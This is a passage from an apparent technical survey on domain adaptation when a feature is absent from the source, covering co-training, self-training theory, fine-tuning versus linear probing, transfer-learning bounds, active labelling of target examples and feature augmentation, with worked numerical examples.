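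This is the idea behind co-training, in which two models with separate sets of features, or views, supply pseudo-labels for each other. It works here because the noise in x1 is independent of the noise in x2. Within each class, the errors in the pseudo-labels are therefore unrelated to x2, so they weaken the pattern between x2 and the label without changing its direction. If the second view contained a feature that shared x1's noise but was unrelated to the label, the second model would learn to repeat the first model's mistakes.

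Real features rarely come in two suitable views. Chen and colleagues therefore designed CODA, short for co-training for domain adaptation, to choose the views itself. It starts with the labelled reviews as the training set and repeats the following steps, usually for 100 rounds:

1. Train two logistic regression classifiers jointly on the training set. No feature may have a nonzero weight in both.
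2. Require that the two are confident about different unlabelled target reviews, so that each has something to offer the other.
3. Move reviews that exactly one classifier is confident about into the training set, with that classifier's answer as the label.

A penalty on the weights controls which features the classifiers use. For each feature, it is proportional to

1 − (correlation with the label in the training set) × (correlation with the predicted label in the unlabelled set).

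The penalty factor is small for a feature that predicts the label in the same way in both sets, and larger than 1 for one that seems to predict opposite labels. At first, "a breeze" has no correlation with the label in a training set of book reviews, so its penalty factor is 1. The factor falls once a few confidently labelled kitchen reviews containing both "excellent" and "a breeze" are added to the training set. The whole penalty also shrinks by a factor of 1.1 each round, which gradually lets the classifier use features that appear only in the target data.

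Chen and colleagues observed this. In the early rounds, with no target labels, source reviews contained 20–35% more of the features in use than target reviews did. After about 40 rounds, target reviews contained more of them.

CODA had the lowest error in 65 of 84 comparisons, which covered 12 pairs of Amazon products with seven different amounts of labelled target data. Self-training, the feature penalty and co-training each reduced the average error. CODA's advantage was largest with few target labels. With 1,600 target labels, every method did about as well as logistic regression trained on all the labelled data.

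The theory behind the second step assumes that the classifiers are never both confident and wrong, but Chen and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail in practice. A confident mistake then enters the training set, and in the next round the classifiers are trained on it as if it were correct.

### How self-training reinforces errors

In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) examine when self-training corrects such mistakes. (This is Yining Chen, not Minmin Chen of the CODA paper.) In their setting, a spurious feature is correlated with the label in the source but unrelated to it in the target, like the grass behind the cows. The remaining features, called the signal, predict the label in the target.

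They study a version of self-training that updates the pseudo-labels after every gradient step. This amounts to minimising the average of e^(−|s|) over the target inputs, where s is the model's score. The loss is low when the model is confident, whether or not it is right. Nothing in it mentions the spurious feature, yet they prove that training drives the weight on that feature to zero under two main conditions:

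- The signal forms well-separated clusters, none of them too wide or too narrow.
- The source model is already fairly accurate on the target and does not rely too much on the spurious feature.

If the model ignores the signal entirely, increasing the weight on the spurious feature moves every score away from 0. This lowers the loss, so training makes the model rely on the spurious feature even more.

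The weight on the spurious feature can also grow when average confidence is high. Suppose the model classifies most inputs correctly with scores around 10, and a small group has scores near 0. The loss is about 0.00005 for each confident input and 1 for each of the others, so the confident majority has almost no influence on the gradient, and the uncertain minority increases the weight as before.

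The second condition excludes the two-cluster problem. The theorem allows rotated features, so we can treat the line joining the clusters as the signal and the perpendicular direction as the spurious feature. A source model that uses only x1 then has a weight of 0.24 on the signal and 0.97 on the spurious feature, but the theorem requires at least 0.5 on the signal. Least squares self-training still succeeds on this problem, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

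Experiments with coloured digits showed that the source model's initial accuracy on the target can affect whether self-training helps. When colour matched the digit in 95% of the source images and was random in the target, self-training raised target accuracy from 82% to 91%. When colour matched in 97%, self-training lowered target accuracy from 72% to 67%. In a test with photographs of celebrities, where hair colour revealed gender in the source, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. In both tests the neglected feature was present in the source but redundant.

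### Gradual shifts

A weak starting point matters less if the data change slowly and the developer has unlabelled examples from the intermediate stages. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) apply self-training to each intermediate domain in turn, so the model only has to label data slightly different from what it last trained on.

To try this on the two-cluster problem, suppose x2 grows through five domains, from 1/16 of its target size to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally its full size. One round of least squares in each domain brings the error down to 2.1%, whereas five rounds on the target alone leave it at 22.1%. Each time x2 doubles, its influence on the next pseudo-labels also doubles, and the model gets past the slow start sooner.

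Kumar and colleagues found similar differences with real images. The first task was to recognise digits that were upright in the source and rotated by 55° to 60° in the target. The second was to identify gender from school portraits taken in 1905–1935 (source) and 1969–1973 (target).

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
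| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The individual examples have to change gradually across the intermediate domains. When Kumar and colleagues instead mixed a growing share of fully rotated digits with upright ones, accuracy was only 33.5%. Each digit was either upright or fully rotated, so the model had no partly rotated digits to learn from. A new phrase that slowly becomes more common in reviews may be closer to this case, since each review either contains it or does not.

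In the theory, the change from one domain to the next is the greatest distance ρ that any input has to move. If the classes stay separable with a margin larger than ρ, each step multiplies the loss by at most 2/(1 − ρ/margin), apart from smaller terms. When ρ is half the margin, this factor is 4, so for an initial loss of 0.1%, the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss of 100% after five steps. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the actual loss grows exponentially.

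They prove that some form of regularisation is essential, even with unlimited data. An unregularised model already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, so training on them need not change it. Using probabilities as pseudo-labels causes the same problem, because the model that produced them already fits them best. In another run with the rotated digits, accuracy was 83.8% with regularisation and yes-or-no pseudo-labels, 45.8% without regularisation, and 44.1% with probabilities.

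### Spreading labels to neighbouring inputs

Many self-training methods for deep networks also require the model to give the same answer to similar inputs, such as two crops of a photograph. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explain how this can correct wrong pseudo-labels. They assume expansion, meaning that for any small set of inputs from one class, the inputs of that class in its neighbourhood are at least c times as probable as the set, where c is greater than 1. If the mislabelled inputs form such a set, they have many correctly labelled neighbours, and a model that must label neighbours alike will give them the correct label because it is the more common one.

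Their theorem requires that c exceed 3 and that the first model mislabel less than a third of each class. The final error is then at most

2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where μ is the share of inputs that lie close to an input of another class. In the bound, c also cannot exceed 1 divided by the largest share of any class that the first model mislabels.

The two-cluster problem barely meets the second requirement, because 30.9% of each class is mislabelled. That limits c to 3.24, so the first term is at least 27.5%. The second term is also large because the clusters overlap. The bound therefore does not guarantee any improvement, even though repeated self-training reduces the error to 2.0%. If a model started with 5% wrong pseudo-labels and the classes were well separated, c could be as high as 20, which would make the first term about 0.5%.

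*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that the pseudo-labels be mostly right in the target, and even allows the source model to be wrong on every target input. The theory assumes that each class consists of smaller groups, such as breeds of dog, and that within each group the source and target inputs are close enough for labels to spread from one to the other. In an image test of this kind, a consistency method did better than domain alignment methods by more than 8%.

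For an absent feature, the assumption requires a chain of similar inputs that leads from the source to the target without passing through another class. The two-cluster problem has no clean chain because the two classes overlap along the line x2 = 0, where the source inputs lie. For reviews, a chain might run from "excellent" alone, through "excellent, a breeze to clean", to "a breeze to clean" alone.

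### Pseudo-labels in recent work

The basic method of self-training has changed little, and *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) still defines it the same way. Recent papers focus more on improving the pseudo-labels, which the survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) calls the key challenge. A common technique is to take the pseudo-label from a lightly altered image and train the model to give the same answer for a heavily altered version.

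*MAST* (2026), on detecting animal sounds in field recordings, describes the difficulty as a product of coverage and accuracy. The pseudo-labelled data match the target only for the share of events that are both covered and correctly labelled. In the two-cluster problem, this share is 69% if the developer keeps every pseudo-label from x1, and about 7% with the earlier confidence threshold. *MAST* shows that the gap between the domains closes as accuracy and coverage improve from round to round, but a weak first model may never start that improvement.

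A confidence threshold can also leave some classes with hardly any examples. *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025) therefore keeps the same number of the most confident images for each predicted class. According to the paper, matching clusters between domains becomes ambiguous under domain shift. It uses a network pretrained on images and text to decide which label belongs to which images. In the two-cluster problem, such outside knowledge could determine which cluster is +1 without relying on x1.

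*SPA++* (2025) notes that self-training relies on accurate initial predictions and assumes that labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution. A feature absent from the source always violates this assumption, and the more the target label depends on that feature, the harder it is to make accurate initial predictions.

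## What pretrained networks keep and what source training distorts

Self-training starts from the source model's own predictions, so it works badly if those predictions don't use the feature that matters in the target domain. A pretrained network may offer a better start because it has already learned from a large and varied collection of text or images. It can represent "a breeze" before training on any labelled book reviews.

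### Features learned before the source labels

A feature absent from the source data gets zero gradient, so its weights stay at their starting values. In a network trained from scratch, those values are small random numbers. In a pretrained language model, they may already make the network respond to "a breeze" much as it responds to "excellent".

A network's representation is the set of values in its last hidden layer, and its head is the final layer, which turns those values into predictions. Suppose one number in the representation is high for both phrases. Training on book reviews gives that number a positive weight in the head, and the head then applies the same weight to kitchen reviews. Pivots work similarly, except that the developer has to choose them.

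*On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023) shows how pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed. Learning everything from n labelled examples gives an error bound proportional to √(C/n), where C measures the complexity of the representation and the head together. Pretraining improves on this bound if there are far more unlabelled examples than labelled ones and C is larger than the complexity of the head alone, because the labels are then needed only to learn the head. The result covers factor models and mixtures of Gaussian clusters, which closely resemble the main directions and clusters in the two-cluster problem.

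### Lost features and unused features

A network can fail on the target because its representation has lost the feature, or because its head gives the feature no weight. Target error alone is not enough to tell these failures apart. In the two-cluster problem, a network whose representation contains only x1 has a target error of 30.9%, and so does one whose representation contains both x1 and x2 but whose head gives x2 a weight of zero.

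A linear probe can distinguish a network that lost x2 from one that only ignored it. The developer freezes the network, fits a new linear head to its representations of some labelled target examples, and tests it on other target examples. With enough labels, the error stays at 30.9% for the network that lost x2 and falls to 2.0% for the other.

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained network on several domains, froze it, and refitted only the head with labels that included the test domain. Across several image benchmarks, accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than that of the best methods without test-domain labels. It was usually close to the accuracy of a whole network trained with the same labels, although on a few domains it was about 5 points lower. Most of the failure on these benchmarks was therefore in the head. Training on the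 source domains had also improved the representation, since refitting the head on the original pretrained features did not reliably work as well.

This may not hold in other settings. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that if ordinary training learns a useful feature poorly, later training with an objective designed for new domains can hardly learn it either. Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained their networks on several source domains at once, which gave a feature more chances to vary than a single source would.

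A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the feature may still be present in an earlier layer or in a form that a linear head can't read. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that when the new data differ a lot from the pretraining data, the final layers of vision transformers lose more of their usefulness than the intermediate layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) probed one such network before and after fine-tuning on four data sets. The final layer did well on flowers and everyday objects, but intermediate layers gained an advantage as the shift grew, for example on images with added noise. A developer who probes only the final layer could therefore conclude that the network has lost a feature that is still present a few layers earlier.

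### How fine-tuning changes a representation

In practice the labels usually come from the source domain, and the developer has to decide how much of the network to train on them. Linear probing trains only the head, while fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and a new head and updates everything. Fine-tuning usually gives better accuracy on the source, and it was the default for years.

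Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that it can do worse than probing on the target. (Three of them also wrote the earlier study of gradual self-training.) Their theory uses a linear network with two layers,

prediction = v · (Bx),

where the matrix B turns an input x with many features into a short representation, and v is the head. They assume that the correct predictor has this form and that the pretrained B is close to the correct one. They have in mind something like 10,000 input features, 100 numbers in the representation, and training inputs that span 5,000 directions.

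As in a one-layer linear model, each gradient step can only add multiples of training inputs to the weights, which here are the rows of B. So if a direction u is orthogonal to all the training inputs, Bu never changes. Fine-tuning changes the representation of source-like inputs and leaves the rest as it was after pretraining, but a single head has to work with both.

Their two-dimensional picture can be worked out with the earlier regression, y = x1 + x2 + noise, where x2 is always 0 in the source and has a variance of 4 in the target. Suppose pretraining on other data has produced one hidden unit,

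h = 0.71x1 + 0.71x2,

which is exactly the right combination. A linear probe on the source learns a head weight of 1.41. The model's weights on x1 and x2 are then both 1, and its target excess risk is 0.

Fine-tuning from a head weight of 0 fits the source equally well but ends with different weights. The head weight and the hidden unit's weight on x1 grow together until their product is 1, reaching 0.88 and 1.13 respectively. The hidden unit's weight on x2 stays at 0.71, so the model's overall weight on x2 is 0.88 × 0.71 = 0.62. The target excess risk is 4 × (1 − 0.62)², or about 0.56. This is worse than the probe, which made no error, but much better than a model that ignores x2, which has an excess risk of 4.

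Stopping earlier would not help, because the weight on x2 keeps rising towards 0.62 during training. Training longer would not help either, because the source error is already at its minimum. In this example, the square of the unit's weight on x1 minus the square of the head weight stays at 0.5 throughout. For the head to reach the 1.41 that x2 needs, the unit's weight on x1 would have to be 1.58, and the model would then multiply x1 by 2.24 instead of 1. Kumar and colleagues' proof uses the same dilemma. The model fails on directions outside the training data if the head stays far from the correct one, but getting the head close changes the representation so much that the model fails on directions within the training data.

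They prove that as the pretrained features approach the correct ones, the target error of probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning, at every point during training. The proof assumes, among other things, that the source inputs lack some directions that occur in the target, as happens when a feature is absent from the source.

With poor features, fine-tuning can do better than probing. If the hidden unit gave x2 twice the weight of x1, probing would return weights of 1 and 2, with an excess risk of 4, while fine-tuning would return 1 and 0.85, with an excess risk of 0.09. Fine-tuning does better here only because its tendency to underweight x2 offsets the pretrained unit's overweighting.

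### The ten data sets

Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on ten shifts between image collections. Averaged over the source data sets, accuracy on new source images was 83% for linear probing and 85% for fine-tuning. On the target images, it was 66% for probing and 59% for fine-tuning.

The theory also suggests fitting the head first by linear probing and then fine-tuning the whole network, because fine-tuning distorts the pretrained features while the head is still being learned. In the regression with a perfect hidden unit, the fitted head already predicts the source as well as possible, so fine-tuning leaves the network unchanged.

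| Source and target | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL, two photograph collections | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a near replica | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of 30 categories | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17, new subtypes of 17 animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
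| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of all ten, including four ImageNet variants | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The combined method also did best on the source, averaging 85.7%. Probing alone beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, closely replicate their source data sets, so they contain few new directions.

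DomainNet and two of the ImageNet variants account for almost 90% of the average 7-point gap, and on most of the other datasets the difference was 6 points or less. Probing still led fine-tuning by 67.1% to 61.3% when the researchers used target labels to choose the stopping point and learning rate, so the gap did not come from fine-tuning for too long.

On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the representations of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. Source images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small. In the linear theory, some directions do not move at all, but real target images share many directions with the source images and moved almost as much. The prediction that representations would move less when fine-tuning followed probing held up better, since both kinds of image then moved by only about 0.001.

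Feature quality mattered as well. When they used an older pretrained network on Living-17, fine-tuning reached 71% on the target and probing only 66%.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The same distortion also appears in other settings. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studied models that several parties train together without pooling their data, after which each party adapts the model to its own data. Models whose features changed more during adaptation lost more accuracy on the other parties' data, and probing before fine-tuning consistently beat the standard methods. *FACT* (2026) applies the same argument to fine-tuning on a small set of selected examples and favors probing in most such cases.

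The ranking of the methods has replicated less well. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, trained a vision transformer on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. Of seven methods, linear probing had the lowest target accuracy, 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73%. Kumar and colleagues had earlier found linear probing 24 points ahead of full fine-tuning on DomainNet.

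Li and colleagues report the peak accuracy during training, which favours a method whose accuracy later declines, but choosing the best stopping point did not reverse the ranking of the methods in the earlier study. The pretrained networks also differed. If ImageNet features are poorly suited to recognising sketches and diagrams, the result fits Kumar and colleagues' condition that the pretrained features must be good. Neither study tests this explanation, and a developer without target labels would struggle to check the condition in advance.

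*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found that probing first was generally ineffective for large pretrained vision transformers. When the new task had few labelled examples, updating the whole network often reduced accuracy even if the head had been fitted first.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, offer a reason why probing first only delays the distortion. In their model, the new task depends on m features that pretraining has learned and one that it has not. A probe cannot add the missing feature, so the head gives the known features too much weight to compensate, about 4% too much for 20 orthogonal features. Once fine-tuning starts to learn the missing feature, the head has to readjust, and the known features shift with it.

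Their alternative is to update the head much faster than the hidden layer. In this regime, a hidden unit's direction changes at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its size. Units that pretraining left unused have small weights, so an unused unit can turn towards the missing feature before the others move noticeably. With d input features, this takes a number of labelled examples proportional to d, regardless of m, while learning the task from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d. In simulations with 20 known features, the method kept them almost intact, as did a penalty on moving the hidden weights away from their pretrained values. Probing followed by fine-tuning distorted the features about as much as fine-tuning alone.

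On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that linear probing before fine-tuning did better than either a faster head or a similar penalty. This is compatible with Boursier and Flammarion's result if the pretrained network already had the features that Living-17 requires. Boursier and Flammarion's labelled inputs also vary in every direction, including that of the missing feature, and labelled source data cannot replace such inputs when the source lacks the feature.

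Fine-tuning can also favour features that the network used before. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simple type of linear network, fine-tuning finds the weights that fit the new labels with the lowest total penalty, and that the penalty is usually smaller for features that were important in pretraining. This could help with redundant features. If pretraining relied on an animal's shape, fine-tuning on cows in pastures might keep using shape even though grass predicts the label just as well. The strength of this preference depends on the initial weights, and smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a network reuse old features while still refining them.

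### Why the best source model may transfer badly

So far the pretrained features have mostly been good ones. Several theories published in 2025 ask what makes them good for a second task.

*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a network that learns one task; its representation is then frozen and a new head learns a second task. The paper calls this fine-tuning, but it is linear probing on target labels. In the linear version, both tasks have independent inputs with equal variance, and the alignment α is the cosine of the angle between the two tasks' correct weight vectors. Learning the first task stretches the representation along that task's direction, and the stretch is greater when the network adapts its features more strongly.

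In the extreme case, the representation collapses to that one direction. With unlimited data on the first task, the share of the second task's variance that the network cannot explain is then

1 − α²,

and more target labels do not reduce it. The table applies their formulas to tasks at an angle of 45°, for which α² = 0.5. "Moderate" means that pretraining has multiplied the squared length of the representation along the first task's direction by five.

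| Target labels per input feature | No pretraining | Moderate feature learning | Extreme feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With very few target labels, the collapsed representation is the best of the three, because the head has only one number to learn. With more labels, it becomes the worst, because it has lost everything outside the old task's direction. With this representation, a few target labels are enough only if the new task projects strongly onto that direction. A feature at right angles to it (α = 0) cannot be learned from the frozen representation.

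Lauditi and colleagues assume unlimited data for the first task in these cases. With limited data, the representation also stretches along directions that only reflect noise in the sample, and pretraining can then give worse results than no pretraining.

A model can be too well tuned to its source even if it has lost no features. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025) studies ridge regression that shrinks the target weights towards the source estimate instead of towards zero. Suppose the target task uses the source's weights at 60% strength and adds some directions of its own. Along the source's direction, the best starting point is then 60% of the source weights, but tuning for the source aims to recover them at full strength. A stronger penalty on the source model brings its weights closer to the right size. If the target used the same weights at more than full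 strength, a weaker penalty would be better.

Hedges proves that, apart from exceptional cases, the best penalty for the source is not the best one for transfer. In the simplest case, with no noise in the source labels, starting from the source estimate helps only if the strength is above 50%, no matter how many target labels there are. The penalty changes only how much of the source's direction carries over, so the target's additional directions still have to come from target data.

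Inheriting weights can hurt a new model if the tasks have little in common. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, model two tasks that share one signal and each have another of their own. When the shared signal is very weak, the inherited weights are large for reasons irrelevant to the new task and amplify its noise, so the new model can do worse than one trained from scratch.

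Networks in everyday use show a similar pattern. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 image networks. The newer set always had higher accuracy on ImageNet, the training task. But the older set did better on classes neither had seen when it spread the images of each class over more dimensions and scored higher on a related measure of separability. This is a correlation, since the two sets differed in many details of training, but it suggests that choosing pretrained weights by source accuracy can select a representation that has discarded too much information.

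### Continuing pretraining on target data

If the representation lacks the target's features, a developer can resume pretraining on unlabelled target data before fitting a head to the source labels. In the PERL experiments, ordinary continued pretraining on reviews from both domains raised BERT's average accuracy by about 4 points.

Kumar and colleagues' satellite test is a less encouraging example from vision. The network was pretrained on unlabelled images from the same satellite collection, but its accuracy in Africa and Europe was below 37% with every method. Even in North America, where its labels came from, it reached only 49% with a probe, and the researchers suspected that the features were not good. The test shows that pretraining on the right kind of data can still leave a weak representation, but without a comparison to a network pretrained on other images, we can't tell whether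 the satellite images helped.

Even a good representation does not by itself determine the label. In the two-cluster problem, suppose continued pretraining compresses each target input to a single number that preserves as much of the variation as possible. That number is proportional to x1 + 4x2. Because x1 also varies in the source, training on the source labels gives the number a positive weight, and the target error falls to 2.0%.

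If the representation can hold two numbers, the network can preserve both x1 and x2 completely. The smallest head that fits the source then uses only x1, and the error returns to 30.9%. The representation includes x2, but the source labels provide no training signal for using it. Compression helped because it tied x2 to x1, but the same kind of compression loses any feature that doesn't fit into the remaining numbers.

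The tie can also be wrong. For example, if the target's log-odds were x1 − 4x2, continued pretraining would still produce the same number and the same head, but 96% of the answers would be wrong.

Broad pretraining has one advantage over continued pretraining because its data may contain something close to the missing labels. A model that has read many reviews with their star ratings, or explanations of why people liked a kitchen gadget, could have learned that "a breeze" is praise. That knowledge comes from outside both domains. But the pretraining data may contain nothing similar for a laboratory test that only one hospital uses or a code that one company invented last year.

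## What a few labelled target examples add

A hospital with its own laboratory test can look up some of its patients' outcomes, and a few of these labels can help more than any amount of source data.

In the two-variable regression, suppose x2 is always 0 in the source and a very large source sample has settled that x1 has a weight of 1. The developer labels m target examples, subtracts x1 from each label and fits the remainder on x2 by least squares. The estimate of w2 has a variance of 1 divided by the sum of the squared x2 values, which averages 1/(4(m − 2)) when x2 is Gaussian with variance 4. The target multiplies the squared error by 4, so the excess risk is

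1/(m − 2).

With ten labelled target examples, the excess risk is 0.125, whereas unlimited source data leaves it at 4. The variance of x2 cancels out because a higher variance increases the risk from a given error in the feature's weight but also makes the weight easier to estimate.

The formula holds only with three or more labels. With one or two, least squares is occasionally so far off that its average squared error is infinite. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 avoids this and reduces the excess risk from 4 to about 1.8 with one label and 0.9 with two. Even with least squares, a single label gives w2 the right sign about 85% of the time.

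### Where a label is worth most

How much a target label helps depends on which weight is being estimated. If x2 has a variance of 0.01 in the source, a source example adds 0.01 on average to the sum of squares that determines how precisely w2 can be estimated, and a target example adds 4. Ten target labels therefore give as much information about w2 as 4,000 source labels. They give only as much information about w1 as ten source labels, because x1 varies equally in both domains.

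It therefore makes sense to estimate the weights that the source data can determine from that data, and to use the target labels for the missing direction. The table compares this with using the target labels alone. For Gaussian inputs, fitting p weights by least squares to m target labels gives an excess risk of p/(m − p − 1).

| Target labels | Only w2 left to estimate | Two weights, no source data | 51 weights, no source data |
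|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.0 | not determined |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.29 | not determined |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.054 |

With two features, the source data roughly halve the risk, but with 51 the model is unusable without them. Source data that lack a direction are still valuable if the other weights carry over to the target.

### Choosing which examples to label

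Active learning means choosing which examples to label instead of drawing them at random. Here the variance of the estimate depends only on the x2 values, so the developer can choose the examples before labelling anything. Out of 1,000 unlabelled target examples, the ten with the largest x2 in magnitude have an average x2² of about 34, compared with 4 for random examples. Labelling those ten gives an excess risk of about 0.012, a tenth of the figure for ten random examples. It would take nearly 90 random labels to match this.

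For reviews, the developer would look for phrases that are common in the target and absent from the source. If 2% of kitchen reviews contain "a breeze", a random sample of ten has only an 18% chance of including the phrase, so the developer can instead search for ten reviews that contain it.

Labels can also resolve ambiguities that unlabelled data leave open. In the example where the label is the sign of either x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, one label on any input where x2 is larger in magnitude than x1 shows which rule holds, and the average error drops from 35.2% to zero. In the two-cluster problem, the developer could label ten inputs near (0.5, 2), the centre of one cluster. Nearly all will be +1 if the log-odds are x1 + 4x2, and nearly all will be −1 if they are x1 − 4x2. If x2 has no effect, each has about a 62% chance of being +1, and the chance that all ten agree is below 1%.

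A common rule in active learning is to label the inputs on which the current model is least confident. With a source-trained model, this rule would select inputs with x1 near 0, whatever their x2, and would skip a review that says "excellent" and "a breeze" because the model already assigns its prediction high confidence.

Extreme examples help only if the model has the right form. Suppose the effect of x2 levels off once x2 is more than 2 units from zero. The best single weight for the whole target is then 0.68, but fitting the ten extreme examples gives about 0.34. That error adds about 0.47 to the excess risk, which is more than choosing extreme examples reduced it. A mixture of large and moderate x2 values is safer, though somewhat less efficient if the effect is linear.

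### A separate copy of the weights for each domain

So far the weight on x1 was the same in both domains. When some familiar weights differ, the developer has to decide how far to trust the source. Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, gives a method that leaves the decision to ordinary training. It replaces each input x with three copies, one general, one for the source and one for the target, and fills the copy that does not apply with zeros:

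source example: (x, x, 0), target example: (x, 0, x).

The developer then trains any standard model on the labelled examples from both domains. Daumé's example is the word "monitor", which is more often a verb in the Wall Street Journal and more often a noun in reviews of computer hardware. The model can learn this difference through the two domain-specific copies, and still use the general copy to learn from both domains that "the" is a determiner.

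In effect, each domain has its own weights, equal to a general part plus a specific part, as *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) also sets out. Training usually penalises the squares of all three parts. If w_s and w_t are the resulting weights in the two domains, the cheapest way to split them up costs

⅓ × (|w_s|² + |w_t|² + |w_s − w_t|²).

The last term pulls the two domains together unless the labels pull them apart.

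A feature that never occurs in the source gets no such pull. The weight on its source copy stays at zero, and the target labels alone determine the sum of the weights on the other two copies. Splitting a weight of b evenly between those copies gives a penalty of b²/2 instead of b², so the method amounts to ridge regression on the target labels with half the usual penalty. Pooling the two data sets would also learn this weight from the target labels alone. Unlike pooling, augmentation also protects the familiar features whose weights differ between the domains.

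Daumé compared the methods on 20 language tasks. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels on three of them.

| Task | Source labels only | Target labels only | Both pooled | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, newspaper to biomedical abstracts | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 3.61 |
| Phrase boundaries, Switchboard conversations | 15.90 | 4.15 | 4.50 | 3.51 |
| Phrase boundaries, one section of the Brown corpus | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 4.89 |

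In the first two rows, pooling did worse than training on the target data alone, an effect called negative transfer. The newspaper supplied about 950,000 training examples and the abstracts about 11,000, so patterns specific to the newspaper could easily outweigh those specific to the abstracts.

Augmentation did better than target labels alone on all 20 tasks, but on five of the eight sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of varied American texts, it did worse than a model that ignored the target labels. Daumé suspects that the domains there were so similar that a large source sample was more useful than a small target one. Augmentation also triples the number of features, which is a drawback when labels are scarce. Orouji, Liu and Korem (2024), in *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets*, advise caution with the method on small biological data sets,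 and mention reducing the number of features with principal component analysis. That step could discard a missing direction that has little variance.

### When only a few weights differ

An older method that Daumé used for comparison fits the source first and then penalises the squared distance between the target weights and the source weights. Sparse-difference methods penalise the absolute differences instead, which sets most of them to exactly zero. With source weights w_s, they look for the differences δ that minimise

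target squared error of (w_s + δ) + λ × (|δ_1| + |δ_2| + …).

Bastani's *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) develops an estimator of this type. Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, extend the idea to several sources. They prove that when the sources resembling the target are known, the error shrinks faster than it can with target data alone. When those sources are not known, their procedure, Trans-Lasso, identifies them from the data and is robust to uninformative ones. It improved predictions of gene expression in one tissue by using samples from other tissues.

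An absent feature seems ideal for this approach because its source weight is 0 and its difference is one nonzero entry among many zeros, but having to find that entry adds error. As a rough calculation, suppose there are 100 familiar features and one new one with a weight of 1, all with variance 1, and the developer has 50 target labels. Each estimated difference then has a standard error of about 0.14, and the largest of 100 pure-noise estimates is typically about 0.38. A penalty large enough to suppress that noise, say 0.4, also shrinks the real difference from 1 to 0.6, which results in an excess risk of about 0.18.

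The developer can tell from the source inputs which feature never occurs, so they don't need to search for it. If they exempt its weight from the penalty and keep the other 100 weights fixed, the excess risk is 1/48, or about 0.02.

The assumption that few weights differ also depends on how the features represent the missing direction. Suppose the frequencies of two large groups of words always rise and fall together in the source but not in the target. Only one direction is missing, but correcting it may require changing the weight of every word in both groups. The same problem arises when the source never recorded a column that is correlated with many others, because the source weights on those other columns have absorbed part of its effect.

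### Features chosen for predicting source labels

Another way to save target labels is to give the final model fewer features. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, start from a pretrained network that represents each input by, say, 1,024 numbers. (This is Annie Chen; the papers on CODA and on spurious features are by Minmin Chen and Yining Chen.) The method has two steps:

1. On the source labels, find the direction in the representation that best predicts the label. Then find the best one at right angles to it, and continue until there are d directions.
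2. On the target labels, fit a linear classifier that uses only these d features.

This approach works well when features are redundant. For example, if the first direction captures the grass behind the cows, the second must be orthogonal to it and still predict the label, so it may well capture the animal's shape. A few labelled target examples can then shift the weight from grass to shape.

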